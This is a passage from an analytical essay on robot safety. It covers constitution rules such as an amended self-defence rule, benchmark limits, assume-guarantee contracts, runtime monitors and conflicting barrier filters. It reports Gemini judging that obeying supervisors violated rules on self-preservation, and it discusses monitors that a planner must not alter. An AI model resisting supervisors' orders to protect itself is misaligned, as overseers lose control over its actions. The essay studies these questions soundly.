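The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% overstates what the rules achieved. The researchers asked the model whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the answer violated the constitution when it had one. They accept that the second question is easier. A single line about the good of humanity scored as well as Asimov's laws, which suggests that much of the gain came from the change of question or from any reminder to behave well. The gap between 91.0% and 95.8% is nine answers out of 189. When the researchers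 included answers on which only two people agreed, the amended laws scored 88.2%.

Hostile inputs can defeat rules like these. In an adversarial version of the test, the amended laws scored 45.0%. The highest-scoring constitution, at 92.3%, had 128 rules, each amended up to ten times. It runs to more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Few people would read all of it, which weakens one of the main advantages of a written constitution, that people can read it and object to it.

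### Who loses when a rule bars self-defence

To amend a rule, a language model lists the rule's ethical problems, rewrites it to fix them, and repeats this a set number of times. The *SciFi-Benchmark* rule derived from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots revolt against their makers, originally made an exception for violence "in immediate self-defense". The amended rule instead bans self-defence "if it poses any risk of harm to a human".

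The table applies both wordings literally to four invented cases.

| Case | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| A vandal kicks an empty delivery robot | The robot may hit him | The robot may not |
| A boy runs up to hug a robot, which classifies this as an attack | The robot may hit him | The robot may not |
| A man attacks a robot that is carrying a patient | The robot may push him away | The robot may not, even if the patient will fall |
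| A man attacks a patient beside the robot | Unclear, as nobody is attacking the robot | Still unclear, and any push carries some risk |

The first two cases show how the amendment improves the rule. The original exception let a robot hurt a person to save a machine, and it relied on the robot to recognise an attack. Under the new wording, a robot that wrongly believes it is being attacked no longer strikes the person, and if it is too gentle, the result is a damaged robot.

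In the third case, the change leaves the patient worse off. The amended rule treats a robot carrying a person the same as one carrying nobody, although protecting a robot that is carrying someone also protects that person. It also treats a bruise to the attacker as just as strong a reason to block an action as a broken hip for the patient, because both are a "risk of harm to a human".

The original wording never clearly allowed the robot to protect anybody else, which is the fourth case, because "self-defense" in a rule that begins with "I" most naturally means defence of the robot. The amending model removed the robot's permission to defend itself but did not address whether the robot should be allowed to defend a patient. If a planner applies "self-defense" more broadly, to include defending a person in the robot's care, as Cooney and colleagues do, the new wording forbids that as well.

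A better amendment would split the rule in two. One part could forbid using force to protect the robot for its own sake. The other could allow the robot to block or hold back someone who is about to seriously injure a person, using no more force than necessary. The robot would then have to identify the attacker, which is unnecessary under the amended rule because it bans nearly all force. A designer who doubts that the robot can identify attackers may reasonably prefer the ban, but should state that it leaves patients without this protection.

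The researchers intended these constitutions for research only, and want people to review any rule before a robot uses it. Their results show why reviewing rules one at a time isn't enough. In another question based on *R.U.R.*, scientists are about to dissect two artificial humans. All three people thought that attacking the scientists was wrong and that submitting was acceptable. With the constitution of 128 rules, Gemini also ruled out the attack, but it judged that submitting violated the duty to protect "sentient beings", which it took to include the artificial humans. That duty could give robots a reason to protect themselves even if another rule forbade self-defence.

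Gemini made a similar error about a robot whose supervisors order it back to a radioactive pool. The people found it acceptable for the robot to obey, but Gemini classified obeying as a violation, partly because of rules on self-preservation. The researchers suggest that the constitution did not rank its rules clearly enough.

### A correct answer and a safe movement

All these scores measure judgements about a scene that someone has already described. The question about the custodian states that the floor is wet. A real robot would have to notice the water in a camera image, recognise that it endangers the children about to leave their classrooms, and put up the sign without knocking anyone over. An error at any of these steps could injure somebody, even if the model would have answered the written question correctly.

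In AutoRT, robots often failed at tasks that the critic had already approved. The picking routine succeeded in 21% of its attempts and the learned action model in 4.7%, while human operators using the same kind of robot succeeded in 82%. Robots have improved since then, but unlike a failed attempt to pick up a sponge, a failed attempt to hold an attacker's arm might hurt someone.

More recent tests on physical robots have mostly examined whether the robot refuses or stops. In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated a robot that rejected actions its constitution forbade. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is better evidence than a model's written answer because the robot had to detect a real person. But Google ran the test itself, and Google DeepMind's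 *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

In both demonstrations the correct response was to do less, so a robot that never moved would get full marks on tests like these. A robot that defends people would also need tests in which standing still is wrong, perhaps with padded dummies as attacker and victim.

Timing also matters, but a written benchmark would give a slow model and a fast one the same score. In an invented example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the model takes one second to notice, and the robot takes another half-second to stop. The person covers 2.4 metres before the robot stops. If the model takes three seconds to notice, the person covers 5.6 metres, which is longer than many kitchens.

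A robot also has to be much more reliable than a good benchmark score implies. Two industrial standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, grade safety functions by how dependably they must work. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* presents these standards as a goal that models could reach once they have closed the gaps in the tests. Suppose a home robot faces ten situations a day in which a wrong decision could hurt someone, and it handles 99% of them safely (again, invented figures). It would still make about 36 dangerous mistakes a year.

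## Verifying a force module together with the rest of the robot

The language model is only one of the modules that decide how a robot moves. A force limiter may cap how hard the robot pushes, a governor may block its plans, and other software detects people and drives the motors. Engineers can test each module separately or prove that it has certain properties, as Dennis and colleagues did with their governor. But a robot whose modules all pass can still hurt someone, because the modules affect one another.

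### How two safe modules become unsafe together

The most direct cause of conflict between modules is a shared actuator. A robot has one set of wheels, so a module that keeps it away from bystanders and a module that helps it escape from attackers send commands to the same motors. Each module may work perfectly when tested with the other switched off.

Modules also contain assumptions that go out of date. For example, a factory arm might keep a speed limit calculated for a lighter load than it now carries. The software that enforces the limit would still pass its original test.

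One module can also corrupt the information that another needs. Some robots locate people by lining up a camera image with a laser scan. If the robot turns too fast, the image and the scan no longer match, and the software reports people in the wrong place. A module that quickly turns the robot to face an attacker could therefore give the collision-avoidance module the wrong position for a bystander. In a similar incident at sea in 1991, one ship's chaff set off another ship's gun.

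### Contracts between modules

An assume-guarantee contract states these dependencies as an assumption *A* about a module's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about what the module does. The module satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* does. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, also handles the probability that a module satisfies its contract, which suits neural networks because they seldom satisfy one every time. If, hypothetically, five modules each violated their contracts in 1% of encounters, the whole robot could fail in up to 5% of encounters.

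A module also satisfies its contract whenever its assumption *A* is false, whatever it outputs. If the software that locates people assumes the robot turns slowly, it can report a bystander in the wrong place during a fast turn without breaking its contract. Some other module has to keep *A* true, and that module's designer may not know this.

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) use the contracts of the whole robot and of the neighbouring modules to calculate what a missing module must do. The module may rely on the robot's assumption and the neighbours' combined guarantee. It must ensure that the robot's guarantee and the neighbours' combined assumption both hold. A designer who knows only the robot's mission will aim for the robot's guarantee and may violate the neighbours' assumption.

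The method was tested on a simulated warehouse robot that had to drive 12 metres, stay 0.40 metres away from a worker crossing its route, and stop at a dock. The missing module set the robot's speed and turn rate. The person-detection software could locate the worker to within 0.30 metres, as long as the robot turned no faster than 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) per second while she was in view.

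The calculated contract includes that turning limit and a much larger clearance. Allowing for errors in the measured positions raises the required clearance from 0.40 to 0.74 metres. The robot and the worker may also have moved since the last observation. Suppose that observation is 0.4 seconds old, the next command is 0.05 seconds away, and the two approach each other at the assumed maximum of 2 metres per second. The robot then needs a reported clearance of about 1.64 metres to ensure a true clearance of at least 0.40 metres.

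The team asked a language model to write the missing controller. None of the model's own designs passed, so the team had it choose from a menu of 384. A specification that covered only the mission accepted 112 designs, but 88 of them broke the robot's overall requirement when the neighbouring modules performed at the limits of their contracts. The calculated contract accepted 12 designs, all of them safe. It also rejected at least 12 safe designs, so this method can make a designer's job harder than necessary.

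Another controller passed every test of the mission-only specification, even though it spun at 1.2 radians per second before docking and the robot's position-tracking software was reliable only after turns slower than 1.0 radians per second. In all nine simulated runs, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported success. An error of that size would be more serious if the robot were reaching for an attacker's wrist.

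These contracts prove that the robot meets its requirement if every module satisfies its contract and the surroundings satisfy *A*_S. Both conditions need evidence. Damera and colleagues had to change four bounds and repair one module before the simulated parts matched their contracts. Their *A*_S also includes the assumption that no part of the worker's body approaches the robot faster than about 1.5 metres per second, a little above the fastest movement they had measured. An attacker's fist moves faster than that, so the proof would not apply in a fight.

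### A monitor and a simple backup

A planner built on a language model is too large and unpredictable for anyone to prove much about its choices. Engineers can instead add a monitor and a backup controller, both small enough to verify. The monitor checks the robot's state many times a second. If the robot is about to leave the region where it can still stop safely, the monitor gives control of the motors to the backup, which usually just brakes.

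*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends a similar separation, in which a machine-learning classifier can control the motors only after a part that engineers can analyse more easily has checked its output. It also recommends checks while the robot is working, because the surroundings may differ from what its designers assumed. *Predictive Varanus* (2026), a work on such run-time checks, cites existing tools for robots, including SOTER and ROSMonitoring.

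The monitor has to act early enough for the robot to stop before it reaches a person. Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second (invented figures). The robot can travel 0.1 metres before the monitor reacts and another 0.25 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch when a stationary person is still at least 0.35 metres away. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, she covers 0.6 metres in the 0.6 seconds it takes to react and brake, so the distance rises to 0.95 metres.

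If this calculation is right, the proof covers any planner, even a badly trained one, as long as the planner cannot alter the monitor. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect the person, that the monitor runs on time, and that braking is safe wherever the backup might brake. Braking is not always safe for a robot that uses force. If it is holding an attacker away from a patient, stopping its motors may let the attacker reach the patient.

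### Barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety rule into a margin *h*, such as the distance to a person minus the distance the robot must keep. The robot is at its limit when *h* is zero. A safety filter allows only commands that satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant the designer chooses.

With α at 1 per second, a margin of 0.3 metres may shrink by at most 0.3 metres per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres by at most 0.1, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. The margin at time *t* is therefore never less than *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which gets smaller but never reaches zero. The filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the robot's ordinary controller sent, as Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*.

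This proves that a robot starting with a positive margin will keep one. The proof assumes that the sensors measure *h* correctly, that the filter updates the command continuously, that at least one permitted command always exists, and that the motors can carry it out.

Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, tested what happens when a robot can't brake as hard as its safety filter assumes. In their simulation, a person walked straight at a heavy drone from 91 different starting conditions, while the filter used the braking figure for a drone that could brake harder. At the setting that let the drone brake latest, it came too close to the person in 48% of the encounters, but it never did with the correct braking figure.

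### A bystander ahead and an attacker behind

The assumption that a permitted command exists can fail when two filters control the same wheels. In an invented example, a robot moves along a narrow corridor at a speed *u* of at most 1 metre per second. A bystander stands still ahead of it, and an attacker approaches from behind at 0.8 metres per second. Both filters use α = 1 per second.

- The bystander filter has a margin of 0.3 metres, which shrinks at the robot's speed. It requires −*u* ≥ −0.3, so *u* ≤ 0.3.
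- The self-protection filter has a margin of 0.2 metres, which changes at the rate *u* − 0.8. It requires *u* − 0.8 ≥ −0.2, so *u* ≥ 0.6.

The robot can satisfy either filter alone, but no speed satisfies both. An engineer who tested each filter separately would approve both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for one kind of barrier and warns that applying it to several barriers separately does not show that a robot can satisfy them together.

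The software must still choose a speed. If it gives both violations equal quadratic penalties, it minimises (*u* − 0.3)² + (0.6 − *u*)² and chooses 0.45 metres per second, which breaks both requirements. If it ranks the bystander first, it chooses 0.3 metres per second, which keeps the bystander safe but sacrifices the robot. The table shows what follows if the robot keeps recalculating and can change speed instantly.

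| Rule for combining the filters | Speed at the start (m/s) | Attacker too close after | Bystander too close after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 0.45 | 0.55 s | 0.69 s |
| Bystander first | 0.30 | 0.36 s | Never |
| Self-protection first | 0.60 | Never | 0.47 s |

With equal penalties, the robot is too close to both people within 0.7 seconds, although the compromise looks reasonable. Ranking the bystander first is better for him, at least until the attacker reaches the robot and perhaps shoves it forward, a possibility neither filter includes. The ranking is also harder to accept if the robot is carrying a patient, who would be sacrificed with it.

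No speed could preserve both margins for long. They add up to 0.5 metres, and the attacker's approach reduces that total by 0.8 metres per second whatever the robot does. With α raised to 2, both filters at first allow any *u* from 0.4 to 0.6, but they conflict again after an eighth of a second. The robot needs another way out, such as a side door, but these filters control only its speed along the corridor.

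If the man behind stood still, the robot could satisfy both filters by stopping. More generally, *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that a filter can satisfy any number of barriers at once if nothing in the system moves without a command. When people are moving around the robot, this result needs a further condition.

### Ranking rules or dropping them

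The order in which a robot's filters run can determine whether it protects itself or a bystander, even if nobody chose to rank one above the other. If the bystander filter runs first, it cuts the speed to 0.3, and the self-protection filter then raises it to 0.6. If the self-protection filter runs first, the final speed is 0.3.

*Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes hardware tests in which the researchers used this effect deliberately. The robot had limits on collisions, bending and motor movement. The researchers treated all three as equally important and assumed that the robot could satisfy them all. For extra protection, they applied the collision limits last, so that no other limit would change the result.

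Luo and colleagues prefer an explicit ranking to weights. In the corridor, penalising a violation of the bystander's rule 100 times as heavily gives a speed of about 0.303, which still breaks that rule slightly. Under a strict ranking, the robot can use a less important rule only to choose among the commands that the more important rules allow.

They tested this on a Franka Emika Panda arm that a person can guide by a handle. Joint limits and collision avoidance always came first. Below them came a limit on the arm's kinetic energy and the force the person should feel, and the team tried ranking each above the other. Ranking the energy limit higher kept the arm within it but changed the force at the handle. When the force ranked higher, the arm behaved more as intended at the handle but sometimes exceeded the energy limit. A computer simulated the person's push in this comparison to make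 it repeatable.

Ranking the rules determines which one gives way when two conflict, but it does not help if the rules at the top contradict each other. Luo and colleagues suggest helping the operator avoid such situations, for instance with guidance through a virtual-reality headset. That guidance would not reach a bystander or an attacker, who would not be wearing the headset.

Another option is to drop some rules and enforce the rest fully. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* that penalties can produce small violations of many rules when the robot could have satisfied most of them. They detect contradictions with Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. In the corridor, the requirements are *u* ≤ 0.3 and −*u* ≤ −0.6. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is false, so they contradict each other.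 The lemma guarantees that every contradictory set of linear requirements has a weighted sum like this.

The method always enforces "hard" rules and selects which "soft" rules to drop. It assumes that the hard rules never conflict, so in the corridor a designer would still have to decide which filter is soft.

Even when a command satisfies every barrier, *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) concludes that the running system is safe only under further conditions, including that the functions involved do not change abruptly.

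### Conflicts in a simulated warehouse

Wu and colleagues proved that conflicts are unavoidable in a common kind of filter that handles each pair of robots separately. If two robots approach a third from opposite sides, each pair's filter treats all of the middle robot's braking as available to that pair. In some positions, every pair still has a positive margin, but two of the robots will come too close no matter what the three do. Such positions still exist in large enough teams even if every robot keeps a fixed share of its braking in reserve.

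The team then simulated eight robots and four people who ignored them in a 12-by-12-metre space. Every 40-second run broke at least one distance limit without the filter, compared with 22% of runs with it. With 32 robots in four times the space, 70% of filtered runs broke a limit. Each of the 466 violations that the team traced occurred within a second after a conflict, although conflicts were uncommon overall.

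Most violations were fairly small. The median deepest intrusion was 10% to 17% of the required distance, depending on the scenario. In more than half of the violations, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began, so people may often have been walking towards robots that had no room to move away.

When no command met every requirement, this filter gave all violations the same penalty weight, much like the equal-penalty rule in the corridor. Intruding on a person's space therefore counted the same as intruding on another robot's. The researchers list giving priority to people as a next step.

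They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through rewards and penalties. The penalties discouraged it from getting into situations where no command met every requirement. Such situations became 18% to 41% less frequent, and the share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 12% for eight robots and from 70% to 65% for 32. The filter was still needed, because without it the same learned controller broke a limit in every run.

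A cruder filter was sometimes safer. It treated unfamiliar robots as if they had the weakest brakes and strictest limits of any known type. With two new kinds of drone and a forklift in the team, 17% of its runs had a violation, compared with 20% for the main filter. But it stopped the new drones at a zone they were allowed to cross, so the team made only 65% as many deliveries.

### How much testing would be enough

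Testing can reveal conflicts that nobody thought of, but the number of cases grows quickly. If a robot has five modules with four modes each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of modes. An engineer can cover every pair of modes from different modules with as few as 16 combinations, but those tests may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular modes are active at once.

Detecting rare failures also takes many repetitions. If a robot injures someone in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of *N* independent encounters without an injury is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 0.9999^*N* to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 30,000 encounters without an injury. If one injury occurs, the total rises to about 47,000.

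Running 30,000 encounters at one a minute, day and night, would take three weeks. Repeating them for each of the 1,024 combinations would take 58 years. A simulation can run much faster, but its results are only as accurate as its model of people. The encounters also have to be independent and typical of real use. If an actor makes the same lunge in the same corridor 30,000 times, the tests provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent, typical encounters would.

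Damera and colleagues' experiment shows how little a short test can reveal. A controller that the language model had picked under the mission-only specification passed all 30 standard runs. By the same formula, 30 runs without a failure establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. The team then searched for difficult conditions that the neighbouring modules' contracts still allowed, such as position errors close to their limits. Under these conditions, the controller broke the 0.40-metre limit in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 0.14 metres of the worker.

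That failure rate does not apply to ordinary conditions, because the team had looked for conditions likely to cause failure. A controller chosen under the calculated contract stayed more than 1.4 metres away in the same conditions, though the team ran it only four times. Contracts can therefore make testing more efficient by identifying the conditions in which failure is most likely. The 2021 white paper recommends combining proofs, simulations and physical tests, because proofs may depend on simplified models and physical tests can't cover every case.

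### Whether anyone has verified a whole robot

It is unclear whether any published study verifies a module that uses force on people together with the rest of the robot. The studies described above do not. Wu and colleagues and Damera and colleagues simulated robots whose task was to avoid people. Luo and colleagues used a real robot arm, but their software limited its motion and did not decide when to use force against someone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites verification studies of a robotic home assistant and of a system for grasping space debris, which applies force to objects.

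Dennis and colleagues came closer, because their robot may deliberately bump into a person to keep her out of a hole. They proved that if the robot detected the danger and had a clear path to her, she would not fall in. But the proof covers only their 25-square grid, which labels collisions without modelling the speed or force that could injure someone.

A proof about a complete robot would also depend on assumptions about the world around it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on verifying and controlling machines with software. Of the labels given to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% sensing or perception. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because the survey left out research on how people interact with such machines.

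For a robot that defends people, the most important assumptions are the neglected ones, such as the assumption that its camera can tell the victim from the attacker. A proof that the robot never pushes harder than 140 newtons would still hold if the camera had confused the two.
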